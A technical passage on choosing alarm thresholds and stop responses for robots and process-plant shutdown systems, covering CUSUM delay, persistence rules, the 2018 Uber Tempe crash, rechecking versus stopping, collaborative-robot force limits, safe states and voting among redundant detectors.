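Making false alarms ten times too rare adds 56 euros to the cost, while making them ten times too common adds 268 euros. Detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so when each moment of delay costs about the same, it is safer to err towards fewer false alarms.

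### When a late alarm is a missed fault

Many robot faults must be detected by a deadline, and this reverses the advice. Suppose an arm starts to force a misaligned plug, the connector breaks after 0.8 seconds, and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop. The alarm has to come within 0.6 seconds, or 12 readings if the sensors supply 20 independent readings a second. For a shift of one standard deviation, a CUSUM with *h* = 5 takes 10.4 readings on average and one with *h* = 6 takes 12.4. The higher setting makes false alarms 2.7 times rarer, but its average delay is too long for the arm to stop in time. Some alarms will be late even at *h* = 5, because individual delays vary.

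An alarm that comes too late to prevent any damage only adds the cost of the stop, so the detection rate in the cost formula should include only alarms that leave enough time to act. To estimate that time, engineers need to know the last moment at which the robot can still recover, which they can find by experiment.

The cost of delay can also change with the time of day or the stage of a task. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, set thresholds for a simulated water network whose pressure sensors an attacker may falsify. The damage in each hour is proportional to the demand for water. The loss over a day is

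*C* × *FP*(*η*) × *T* + the damage in every hour from the start of the attack to the alarm,

where *C* is the cost of a false alarm, *FP*(*η*) the false-alarm rate at threshold *η*, and *T* the 24 hourly decisions. The attacker knows the threshold and starts at the most damaging hour.

The best fixed threshold gives a delay of 5 hours when the false-alarm cost is 7, and 6 hours when it is 8. In the second case, the total loss is 181.86. Letting the threshold change during the day, at a cost of 10 per change, cuts this loss to 138.88. The best schedule allows a delay of 23 hours until late morning, when demand is low, and then lowers the threshold to cut the delay to 1 hour during the early-afternoon peak. If each change costs 45 or more, a fixed threshold is better.

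A plant should be careful about copying these settings for ordinary faults. The calculation assumes that one attack happens each day, at the worst time, whereas a fault such as a worn bearing is rarer and isn't timed to do the most damage. Both assumptions favour a sensitive detector. The fixed threshold for a false-alarm cost of 8 raises false alarms in about 43% of hours, or ten a day, which few plants would accept. The principle of varying the threshold carries over better than the numbers. For example, a robot can use a lower threshold while pressing on a part than while moving through empty space.

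### Persistence rules and time gates

Many plants use something simpler than a CUSUM. A persistence rule raises an alarm only if at least *k* of the last *m* windows cross the threshold, and a time gate ignores any crossing shorter than a set time. Suppose a detector scores ten separate windows a second and 1% of normal windows cross the threshold. If windows are independent, the averages are:

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Delay if 90% of faulty windows cross | Delay if 50% cross |
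|---|---|---|---|
| Any one window | 10 seconds | 0.11 seconds | 0.20 seconds |
| 2 of the last 3 | 8.5 minutes | 0.22 seconds | 0.47 seconds |
| 3 in a row | 28 hours | 0.37 seconds | 1.40 seconds |

Requiring three crossings in a row works very well for a clear fault, since it removes nearly all the false alarms and delays detection by only a quarter of a second. The same rule takes 1.4 seconds to detect a weak fault, because a single quiet window restarts the count. A CUSUM that added up the same crossings would take roughly 0.9 seconds with as few false alarms, because a quiet window would lower its total without resetting it to zero.

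Overlapping windows can make a persistence rule almost useless. If each window holds 100 readings and advances by one, a single electrical spike stays inside 100 windows in a row. Three consecutive crossings then give little more evidence of a fault than one. To filter out such spikes, the rule has to require crossings that persist for longer than the window's length.

In *Adaptive multi-scale threshold with time-gated evaluation for real-time Fault detection*, Aldrini and Chihi (2026) applied a time gate to motor currents on a laboratory conveyor that sorts parts. The gate ignored threshold crossings shorter than 0.01 seconds, the interval between two sensor readings. They report detection rates of 98.6% for a blocked carrier, 96.9% for a worn belt and 83.3% for brief disturbances at a milling station, with no false alarms and no delay.

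These figures rest on little data. The absence of false alarms in normal operation was observed over only ten fault-free cycles of 37 to 48 seconds each, or six to eight minutes in total. By the 3/*T* rule, that is compatible with a rate of more than 20 false alarms an hour. Aldrini and Chihi also used the same cycles to build the thresholds.

In the fault tests, Aldrini and Chihi counted a sample as faulty whenever their own detector crossed its threshold, before applying the gate. The gate can only remove crossings, so, as they acknowledge, the number of false positives is zero by construction. The detection rates measure the share of the detector's own crossings that survived the gate. The delay is zero because they dated each alarm to the first sample outside the limits, although the gate cannot confirm a crossing until the set time has passed. The method also cannot score a working period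 until it has ended, because it first stretches or shrinks the whole period to 100 points.

Their test of longer gates, up to 10 seconds, is more useful. The long blockage at the handling station remained detectable at every gate length. At the other two stations, detection fell as the gate approached the length of the fault. A time gate therefore delays every detection and also sets a minimum duration for the faults a plant can detect.

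### The one-second pause in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

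The system had a delay called "action suppression". When it detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began.

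| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar first detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.5 | 44 | The system sees an object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Steering around her is no longer possible; the system recognises an emergency and the pause begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | The pause ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
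| 0.02 | 39 | The operator starts to steer |

The pause for checking took 1.0 of the remaining 1.2 seconds. A one-second pause may be harmless when a hazard is five seconds away, but the length of this pause did not depend on how much time was left.

Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the woman's death. A separate rule allowed hard braking only if it could avoid a collision, and by 1.2 seconds before impact the system's permitted braking could no longer do so. Without the pause, the car would have sounded its alert and begun to slow gently one second earlier. If Uber had removed both the pause and the braking rule, the car could have started braking hard at once, but the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, instead of 39.

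The system had already detected the pedestrian 4.4 seconds before it recognised the emergency, but it kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her earlier positions, so the system could not work out that she was crossing. This was like resetting a CUSUM to zero at every change of label. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

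The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

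After the crash, Uber shortened the pause in stages and then removed it, and allowed hard braking to lessen an impact. It reported no increase in false hard braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45 and had improved the rest of the software, so the result does not show that the original system could have done without the pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 kept track of the pedestrian, predicted her path and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the collision. Better tracking gained about three seconds, while removing the pause could have gained one second at most.

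## Slowing, rechecking or retrying instead of stopping

Uber's one-second check used up time the car needed for braking. Machines with more time can recheck a suspicious signal, slow down or repeat a step, which often costs much less than stopping. When a false alarm costs less, the best alarm threshold is lower.

In the screwdriving cell, a false stop costs 40 euros and a missed fault costs 4,000, so setting A is cheaper than the more sensitive setting B. The controller could instead slow the spindle, at 4 euros a time. If slowing prevents as much damage as stopping, the cost ratio rises from 100 to about 1,000 and B becomes cheaper. If slowing prevents only a fifth as much, the ratio is about 200 and A is cheaper again.

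### A rule for three actions

A controller can also vary its response with the anomaly score, letting ordinary cycles continue, rechecking doubtful ones and stopping the most suspicious. The idea goes back to a 1970 rule by C. K. Chow for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of a fault is between 20% and 80%. This range is symmetrical because false alarms and missed faults have the same penalty.

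A recheck can be wrong, unlike a refusal to answer. Medicine has a rule for this case, which de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, trace to Pauker and Kassirer. Doctors should leave the patient untreated below one probability of disease, treat without testing above a higher one, and test and act on the result in between. The rule's formulas don't account for the test's expense or harm, but de Rooij and colleagues warn that either may make the test not worth doing, even in that middle range.

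Adding that cost gives a rule for machines. Let *q* be the probability that a cycle is faulty and *r* the cost of a recheck. The recheck catches a share *D*<sub>r</sub> of faulty cycles and wrongly condemns a share *F*<sub>r</sub> of normal ones. The expected costs are:

- continue: *qC*<sub>miss</sub>
- recheck: *r* + *q*(1 − *D*<sub>r</sub>)*C*<sub>miss</sub> + (1 − *q*)*F*<sub>r</sub>*C*<sub>FA</sub>
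- stop: (1 − *q*)*C*<sub>FA</sub>.

Rechecking is cheaper than continuing when

*q* > (*r* + *F*<sub>r</sub>*C*<sub>FA</sub>) / (*D*<sub>r</sub>*C*<sub>miss</sub> + *F*<sub>r</sub>*C*<sub>FA</sub>),

and stopping is cheaper than rechecking when

*q* > ((1 − *F*<sub>r</sub>)*C*<sub>FA</sub> − *r*) / ((1 − *D*<sub>r</sub>)*C*<sub>miss</sub> + (1 − *F*<sub>r</sub>)*C*<sub>FA</sub>).

Suppose the cell rechecks a screw by applying the final torque again and measuring whether the screw turns further. Suppose also that this costs 2 euros, catches 90% of faults and wrongly rejects 2% of good screws. These figures are also invented. The lower threshold is then 2.8/3,600.8, or 0.08%, and the upper one is 37.2/439.2, or 8.5%. With only two actions, the single threshold was 1%. If a recheck cost more than about 35 euros, the band between the thresholds would vanish and the cell should never recheck.

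About 15% of setting A's alarms are real, so on average they justify a stop. Of the extra alarms that only setting B raises, about 0.4% are real, which justifies a recheck.

| Average cost per shift (euros) | False stops | Rechecks | Missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on A's alarms | 399 | 0 | 800 | 1,199 |
| Stop on B's alarms | 1,996 | 0 | 160 | 2,156 |
| Recheck all of B's alarms | 40 | 104 | 944 | 1,088 |
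| Stop on A's alarms, recheck B's extra ones | 431 | 80 | 224 | 735 |

These figures assume that the recheck is equally good at finding every fault. A recheck that uses the same torque sensor as the detector will probably miss many of the same faults. This matters little for B's extra alarms, where the recheck is worthwhile if it catches more than about 18% of the faults. But to replace the stops on A's alarms, it would have to catch about 95%.

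The time a recheck takes also affects the upper threshold, which would fall from 8.5% to about 5% if a faulty screw did another 300 euros of damage before the recheck finished.

A plant without calibrated probabilities can instead choose the two points on the ROC curve that minimise the total cost, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) explains. Setting the band by intuition is risky. In studies reviewed by de Rooij and colleagues, the calculated thresholds for treating one form of tuberculosis were around 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%.

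### Stopping only for hard contacts

Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, commonly stop at any touch. The robot-safety standard ISO 10218-2 allows contact if the force stays within limits for the part of the body, so some of these stops are unnecessary. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2026), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, programmed a robot to detect every contact but stop only when the estimated force exceeds the limit. For the back of the hand, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot clamps the hand against something and 280 newtons if the hand can move away. The estimate is

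*F*<sub>est</sub> = *v*√*k* / √(1/*m*<sub>R</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>H</sub>),

where *v* is the speed of the part of the robot that makes contact, *k* the stiffness of the body part, and *m*<sub>R</sub> and *m*<sub>H</sub> the masses of the robot and the body part. The formula treats the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision. Rustler and colleagues set *k* to 75,000 newtons per metre and *m*<sub>H</sub> to 5.6 kilograms, the average mass of an arm. With a robot mass of 5 kilograms and a speed of 0.4 metres a second, the estimate is about 178 newtons. The robot would stop if it might be clamping a hand but continue after a free impact.

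They compared three strategies:

- **Factory:** the robot stops at every contact.
- **Fixed Mass:** *m*<sub>R</sub> is half the combined mass of the moving links up to and including the one that made contact.
- **Adaptive Mass:** *m*<sub>R</sub> is the effective mass, which measures how strongly that link, in the arm's current pose, resists a push along its direction of motion. It equals 1/(*u*<sup>T</sup>*JM*<sup>−1</sup>*J*<sup>T</sup>*u*), where *u* is the direction, *M* the arm's inertia matrix and *J* the matrix that converts joint speeds into the link's speed.

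The real robot was a UR10e arm covered with 11 pressure-sensitive pads. Rustler and colleagues also simulated this arm and a KUKA LBR iiwa 7, which senses contact through torque sensors in its joints. In each run of a mock pick-and-place task, the real arm hit three hanging buckets of stones and pressed on a force gauge fixed to a table. The buckets represented human arms, and the gauge represented a trapped hand. Each stop lasted at least a second. The table shows averages at 600 millimetres a second, from 10 runs per strategy on the real arm and 100 in simulation.

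| Robot | Factory | Fixed Mass | Adaptive Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real UR10e | 14.5 s, 8 stops | 10 s, 6 stops | 8 s, 4 stops |
| Simulated UR10e | 11.5 s, 4.5 stops | 9 s, 3.5 stops | 7.5 s, 2.5 stops |
| Simulated KUKA | 11 s, 4.5 stops | 10 s, 4 stops | 8 s, 3 stops |

Rustler and colleagues report a productivity gain of over 45%, meaning that task time on the real arm fell from 14.5 to 8 seconds. At 400 millimetres a second, both estimating strategies took 6.3 seconds, 70% less than the 21 seconds Factory took. But this task consists largely of collisions, so a factory robot that rarely touches anyone would save far less time.

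The average measured force never exceeded the estimate, but individual presses varied widely, which makes the safety margin less certain. In 60 presses on the gauge at 400 millimetres a second, the force averaged 117 newtons after correction for foam padding, compared with an Adaptive Mass estimate of 175. The standard deviation was 53 newtons, so if the forces were normally distributed, about one press in seven exceeded the estimate. Some of the variation came from the measurement itself.

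For free impacts, Rustler and colleagues calculated the average force from how far a bucket swung. At 600 millimetres a second, it was 198 newtons if contact lasted 20 milliseconds and 132 newtons if it lasted 30. The formula's estimate was 280 newtons, but that is for the peak force, which in a spring-like collision is about 1.6 times the average. The peak would therefore have been about 310 newtons for the shorter contact, above both the estimate and the limit, and about 207 newtons for the longer one. The video was not enough to determine which duration was right.

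Rustler and colleagues identify several situations in which an estimate is, or could be, too low:

- On the simulated KUKA at the two lower speeds, Fixed Mass gave lower forces than Adaptive Mass and stopped less often.
- The model of the arm may be inaccurate, or omit a part the robot is carrying.
- The sensors may attribute the contact to the wrong link.
- A slanted surface may strike in a direction in which the effective mass is higher than in the direction of travel.

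The formula also assumes that the person is standing still, so a hand moving towards the robot would make the estimate too low.

Safety depends on detecting the contact under the Factory strategy, but under Adaptive Mass the robot can detect a contact perfectly and still fail to stop because it underestimates the force. For example, if the formula uses an effective mass of 5 kilograms at 600 millimetres a second, it gives 267 newtons and the robot continues. If the robot is carrying a part that raises the effective mass to 8 kilograms, the correct result is 298 newtons and the robot should have stopped.

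Even a correct stop comes too late to reduce the force of the first impact. The real arm took a median of 0.22 seconds to stop, while a free impact lasted 0.02–0.04 seconds. Stopping limits clamping and further pushing, but the initial force depends on the robot's speed and mass at contact. Rustler and colleagues suggest planning movements so that the force at likely collision points always stays within the limits.

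### Retrying and slowing on a soldering line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* describes a motor-assembly station belonging to the robot maker Neuromeka. Two arms insert three cables into each motor and solder them, while a sensor under the motor measures the insertion force. If a cable sticks, the arm pulls it back by 2.5 to 4 millimetres and tries again, so a false alarm causes only a brief repeat.

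The station made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes. In two of the 324 insertions, the cable caught on the edge of its hole, then snapped in and vibrated. The detector registered a complete insertion during the vibration, so the controller ended the step, and the cable settled only partly inserted. After this run, Neuromeka's engineers built handlers for eight anomalies. The table gives each anomaly's occurrence rate in the run and its detection rate in later tests, where the engineers induced it.

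| Anomaly | Detection method | Recovery | Occurrence | Detection | Time to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong motor size | Outline in camera image | Stop; remove motor | 0% | 100% | 8 s |
| Foreign object or misplaced motor | Vision-language model | Stop; remove or correct | 0% | 98.3% | 8 s |
| Missing or wrong cable | Comparison with normal images | Stop; replace cable | 0.6% | 96.7% | 16 s |
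| Lighting fault or blocked camera | Image brightness | Stop; check light and camera | 0% | 100% | 4 s |
| Insertion ended too early | Success signal must last 0.5 s | Automatic retry | 0.6% | 100% | 0 s |
| Insertion failed | Time limit | Automatic retry with new cable | 0.9% | 100% | 0 s |
| Soldering failed | Cable position after clamp release | Stop; inspect and repair | 0% | 78% | 4–180 s |
| Solder feeder error | Feeder's own error signal | Stop; repair feeder | 0.3% | 100% | 310 s |

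Only the two insertion handlers recover without a person. In the other six cases, the station stops itself, but an operator has to fix the problem. Soldering and feeder faults also require later repairs, which take about 55 and 47 seconds per affected joint. The zeros mean production does not stop, although a retry still takes time and the second handler discards a cable.

The detection rates come from 60 trials that mixed normal and faulty conditions. A rate of 98.3% is 59 out of 60, so it appears to be the share of all trials judged correctly, not the share of faults caught. The table therefore doesn't show how often each handler raises false alarms. The 78% rate for soldering is low enough that operators still inspect finished motors every 12–15 minutes, and the station makes four to six more motors between inspections.

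Even a short recheck adds up when it runs on every cycle. The half-second check would take 162 seconds of robot time over 324 insertions, while an operator repaired the two loose cables in 94 seconds. The check may still be worthwhile, because an operator's time is more valuable than a robot's and an inspector might miss a loose cable.

Neuromeka's station also slows down when people come near. A neural network monitors the surroundings with a laser scanner. The arms drop to 70% of normal speed if something enters an outer zone and stop if it enters the inner one. In replayed recordings from the production of 10 motors with workers present, this system added 9% to production time, compared with 23% for a conventional rule that stopped the arms whenever the scanner registered anything within 20 centimetres of the table. The two systems also detect people differently, so slowing accounts for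 only part of the difference.

At 70% speed, the highest collision energy was 0.295 joules, below the engineers' limits for the hand (0.49) and chest (1.60) but above their limit for the face (0.11). They considered a blow to the face unlikely because the arms work below head height. Meeting the face limit would require slowing the arms to about 43% speed.

### When stopping is not the safe state

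A safe state is a condition in which the hazard at issue cannot cause harm. Cutting the power puts many machines, but not all, into a safe state. The gripper maker Robotiq warns that one of its vacuum grippers drops its load as soon as an emergency stop cuts the power at the robot's wrist, and recommends a backup supply. In an edition of the emergency-stop standard that has since been replaced, ISO (1996) already required that stopping create no additional hazards, and noted that magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep running.

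A drop like this also changes the threshold. Suppose stopping the screwdriving robot while it carries a finished unit destroys 1,000 euros' worth of electronics, whether or not the alarm is true. The cost of a false alarm then rises to 1,040 euros, and the extra cost of a missed fault falls to 3,000 euros. The robot should stop only if the probability of a fault exceeds 26%, compared with 1% when its gripper is empty.

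*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, summarises the three stop categories in the standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 keeps the power on after the stop. A crane can use category 2 if its brakes alone might not hold the load. None of the three is enough for a half-finished weld, where an abrupt stop can leave a crater that later cracks. If nobody is in danger, the welding robot should fill the crater and withdraw the torch before stopping.

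Two-legged robots have no passive safe state while walking. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, point out that removing power makes the robot fall, and braking too hard can also make it fall. If the stop command comes while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. The best way to stop can therefore change within a fraction of a second.

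*ARC-2* (2026) proposes a sequence for withdrawing a robot's permission to act during a longer task, such as moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. The robot slows down, continues to the nearest safe intermediate point, such as a position where the patient is supported, and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody takes over in time, the robot makes a controlled stop. A breach of a hard safety limit can trigger an immediate stop at any stage.

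The exit has to be specific to the task because an anomaly score doesn't indicate whether the robot is carrying a screw or a patient. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends defining approved exits in advance, then testing them by withdrawing permission at random points. Some steps may have no acceptable exit halfway through. In *Handling Overlapping Navigation Commands in RMF*, a discussion of software for robot fleets, a developer gives docking with a payload and entering a lift as examples.

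A machine that has reached a safe state may not be ready to continue its task. *Physical AI* distinguishes between removing the hazard, restoring the conditions the task needs, and resuming the task. A robot that has safely put down a housing still needs to check where the housing is before it drives the next screw.

### The case against graded responses

A retry can repeat the movement that caused the damage, a recheck can clear a real fault, and a slowed machine can still hurt someone. Responses that depend on software judgement are also harder to certify. In a conventional emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, two monitored switches cut the power, with a calculated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. David Brandt, technology chief of Teradyne Robotics, says in Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* that AI is entering robot safety cautiously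 because safety is deterministic and AI is probabilistic. Neuromeka's engineers call their safety monitor a research prototype, not a certified system.

A plant can avoid much of this problem by keeping a certified shutdown function beneath any graded responses and using those responses only where the machine would otherwise have kept running. Rechecking setting B's extra alarms works this way. If the recheck misses a fault, the cell is no worse off than if it had never checked, apart from the resources spent on the recheck. Adaptive Mass, by contrast, cancels stops that the factory setting would have made, so its force estimate becomes part of the safety case and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Rustler and colleagues say their experiments show the method is feasible but do not validate it for use with people.

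A conventional stop does not work as a fallback for a walking robot, because the robot needs its balancing software to stop safely. Ding and colleagues interrupted the safety signal to a humanoid in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. With 95% confidence, these twelve successes rule out only failure rates above about 22% per stop.

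## Combining detectors: missed trips and spurious trips

Engineers who design shutdown systems for process plants have long measured missed trips and spurious trips separately. A typical system monitors one quantity, such as the pressure in a vessel, and closes a valve if it rises too high. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the probability that the system fails to shut down the process when it should, which corresponds to a missed-fault rate. The spurious trip rate is how often the system shuts down the process unnecessarily, which corresponds to the number of false alarms per hour.

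Traditionally, the figures for missed and spurious trips describe equipment failures. Most shutdown circuits use an electric current to keep the plant running and trip it by cutting the current. A switch whose contacts have welded together cannot cut the current, which causes a missed trip. A broken wire cuts the current even when the pressure is normal, which causes a spurious trip.

### Four ways to vote

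A second sensor can reduce either missed trips or spurious trips, depending on whether one sensor or both must signal a trip. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a guide by the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, compares the four common arrangements. One-out-of-one (1oo1) is a single device. In one-out-of-two voting (1oo2), the switches are in series, and either can cut the current. In two-out-of-two (2oo2), they are in parallel, and both must open to cut it. Two-out-of-three (2oo3) trips the plant when any two of three devices signal a trip.

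The simple formulas for the PFD assume that a dangerous failure stays hidden until the next test. Let *λ*<sub>D</sub> be the rate of such failures in one device and *T* the time between tests. At time *t* after a test, the device has failed with a probability of about *λ*<sub>D</sub>*t*, which averages *λ*<sub>D</sub>*T*/2 over the interval. A 1oo2 pair fails only if both devices have failed, with probability (*λ*<sub>D</sub>*t*)², which averages *λ*<sub>D</sub>²*T*²/3. One failure disables a 2oo2 pair, so its PFD is double that of a single device. A 2oo3 group fails if both devices in any of its three pairs have failed, so its PFD is three times that of a 1oo2 pair.

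Let *λ*<sub>S</sub> be the rate at which one device wrongly signals a trip and *R* the time a repair takes. Either device can trip a 1oo2 pair, so its spurious trip rate is 2*λ*<sub>S</sub>. A 2oo2 pair trips only if one device fails (rate 2*λ*<sub>S</sub>) and the other fails before the repair is finished (probability *λ*<sub>S</sub>*R*), which gives 2*λ*<sub>S</sub>²*R*. In a 2oo3 group, any of the three devices can fail first and either of the other two can fail during the repair, which gives 6*λ*<sub>S</sub>²*R*.

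Kenexis starts from a single device with a PFD of 3.3E-2, or 3.3%, and a spurious trip rate of 4.5E-6.

| Voting | PFD formula | PFD | Spurious trip formula | Spurious trips per million hours | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | *λ*<sub>D</sub>*T*/2 | 3.3% | *λ*<sub>S</sub> | 4.5 | 25 years |
| 1oo2 | *λ*<sub>D</sub>²*T*²/3 | 0.14% | 2*λ*<sub>S</sub> | 9.0 | 13 years |
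| 2oo2 | *λ*<sub>D</sub>*T* | 6.6% | 2*λ*<sub>S</sub>²*R* | 0.0029 | 39,000 years |
| 2oo3 | *λ*<sub>D</sub>²*T*² | 0.43% | 6*λ*<sub>S</sub>²*R* | 0.0087 | 13,000 years |

Kenexis gives no units, test interval or repair time. The figures fit the formulas if the trip rates are per hour, a repair takes 72 hours and *λ*<sub>D</sub>*T* is about 0.066, as it would be for a device with 7.5 dangerous failures per million hours and a yearly test.

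Compared with a single device, 1oo2 voting makes missed trips about 23 times rarer and spurious trips twice as common. 2oo2 voting nearly eliminates spurious trips but doubles missed trips. 2oo3 voting reduces both errors but requires a third device and more complicated wiring. Kenexis advises using a single device wherever it meets both targets.

Voting among sensors affects only the sensors' share of the errors. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a function with 2oo3 pressure sensors and two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow. If the valves had the failure rates in the table, they would cause about a thousand times as many spurious trips as the sensors.

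### When devices fail together

It is unrealistic to expect a pair of switches to run for 39,000 years without a spurious trip, because the formulas assume that devices fail independently. One power cut, badly set calibration tool or flooded cabinet can affect all of them. The usual correction is to assume that a fraction *β* of each device's failures affects every device at once. Those failures add *β**λ*<sub>D</sub>*T*/2 to the PFD of a 1oo2 or 2oo3 arrangement, and *β**λ*<sub>S</sub> to the spurious trip rate of a 2oo2 or 2oo3 arrangement.

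If *β* is 10%, the PFD of the 1oo2 pair becomes (0.9 × 0.0657)²/3 + 0.1 × 0.0657/2, or 0.45%, three times the figure in the table. The 2oo3 group trips spuriously once in 250 years instead of once in 13,000. With this *β*, adding devices cannot make either error more than ten times rarer than it is with one device. Ye notes that shared failures usually account for so much of the spurious trip rate that engineers can ignore the rest.

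Missed trips and spurious trips may need different values of *β*. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of a sticking valve actuator, which can prevent the valve from closing in an emergency but cannot make it close too early.

### Learned detectors that err together

A learned detector can misjudge a cycle even when nothing in it is broken. Lundteigen and Rausand call this a false demand, as when a flame detector mistakes reflected sunlight for a fire. In learned detectors, such errors are far more common than hardware failures. Setting A in the screwdriving cell raises ten false alarms a shift, while Kenexis' single device causes one spurious trip in 25 years.

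Missed faults also differ, because a technician replaces a welded switch once a test reveals it, but a detector that does not recognise a certain kind of fault will still not recognise it after the test. Testing more often therefore does not reduce the detector's missed faults. The formulas with *T* and *R* do not apply to learned detectors for this reason, but the voting rules do, with error rates per cycle in place of failure rates.

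Models trained on the same recordings are likely to be wrong about the same cycles. If the recordings cover only one grade of plastic, every model may flag another grade as abnormal. If a fault leaves no trace in the recorded signals, no model can detect it. Training the same network several times from different random starting points helps only with errors that depend on the starting point.

Suppose the cell runs up to three detectors, each at setting A, which misses 10% of faults and raises false alarms on 1% of normal cycles. The table compares independent errors with a case in which all the detectors share 50% of each one's missed faults and 50% of its false alarms. The 50% figure is invented. A false stop again costs 40 euros and a missed fault 4,000 euros.

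| The cell stops if an alarm comes from | Faults missed: independent | Half shared | False alarms: independent | Half shared | Euros per shift: independent | Half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only detector | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1,199 | 1,199 |
| Either of two | 1% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 874 | 1,019 |
| Both of two | 19% | 14.7% | 0.01% | 0.50% | 1,524 | 1,380 |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.03% | 0.51% | 236 | 664 |

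Two-out-of-three voting is the cheapest arrangement in both cases. An engineer who assumed independence would expect it to save 963 euros a shift, but it would save only 535. The cell would also miss twice as many faults as expected and raise 17 times as many false alarms.

A plant can check for shared false alarms quickly by running two detectors on the same normal cycles. Over ten shifts, independent detectors would both raise a false alarm on the same cycle about once, and detectors that shared half their errors would do so about 50 times. Shared misses take much longer to measure. Over 75 shifts, with about 150 faults, independent detectors would both miss the same fault between one and two times, and detectors that shared half their errors would do so about eight times.

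Using different sensors is a more promising way to reduce shared errors than training more models on the same data. For example, Grambow and colleagues' detector barely recognised a missing screw, but this was the easiest fault for Leporowski and colleagues' model, which used torque readings and labelled faults. A change that affects both signals, such as a new screw supplier, could still cause errors in both detectors.

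### How a "safe" failure can cause harm

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, classes a failure as "safe" if it makes the safety function operate spuriously and puts the equipment into a safe state. The label describes the intended result of the trip but not what happens during the shutdown and restart. Lundteigen and Rausand report that the equipment-reliability database OREDA instead classes spurious activation as a critical failure, because it interrupts production.

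Stopping and restarting a plant stresses its equipment, because parts contract as they cool and expand as they heat up again, which can eventually crack them. Start-up is also riskier than steady operation, and Ye points out that each unnecessary restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. Sometimes the trip itself is the hazard, as when an airbag inflates during normal driving.

A spurious trip can also create a real demand on another safety function. Lundteigen and Rausand mention a valve on the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that separates oil, gas and water. If the valve closes while oil and gas are still flowing in, the pressure can rise until a second function has to shut off the supply. Suppose that second function has Kenexis' single-device PFD of 3.3% and is tested yearly. If the outlet valve closes spuriously once in 25 years, the second function will fail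 to respond about once in 770 years. If a learned detector closes the valve once a month, the second function will fail to respond about once in 17 years. Failures increase less steeply than closures because a closure will usually expose a hidden failure before the yearly test does.

The engineer Ed Marszal warns in a Kenexis podcast that hazard reviews often overlook dangerous combinations of shutdown actions. He also describes a reactor for which cutting off the oxygen is better than tripping the whole unit.

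IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process plants, requires every safety function's specification to state a maximum allowable spurious trip rate. The standard gives no formula for calculating the rate, and Lundteigen and Rausand add that it does not explain how the rate should affect the design. Ye finds that engineers often ignore the requirement because they associate spurious trips with safe failures, although frequent trips can lead operators to bypass the function.

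This requirement can be demanding for a learned detector. If the screwdriving cell ran all year, it would complete about 1.1 million cycles. A limit of one spurious trip a year would allow a false alarm on roughly one normal cycle in a million, whereas setting A would cause about 11,000 false alarms a year. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets the limit would take three years of normal operation without a false alarm.

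### A detector that can request a stop but not prevent one

A plant can connect a learned detector so that it can stop the machine but cannot block a conventional safety function. This is one-out-of-two (1oo2) voting between two different kinds of device. Suppose the conventional function fails to respond to 0.14% of the hazards it covers, and the learned detector misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, the combination misses 0.014%. Even if the detector misses every hazard that the conventional function misses, the combination misses 0.14%, the same as the conventional function alone.

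Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce spurious trips but miss about 10% of hazards, some 70 times as many as the conventional function alone. The Adaptive Mass strategy for collaborative robots has the same weakness.

The stop-only arrangement still leaves several errors:

- Both may miss a hazard, particularly one the conventional function was never designed to detect.
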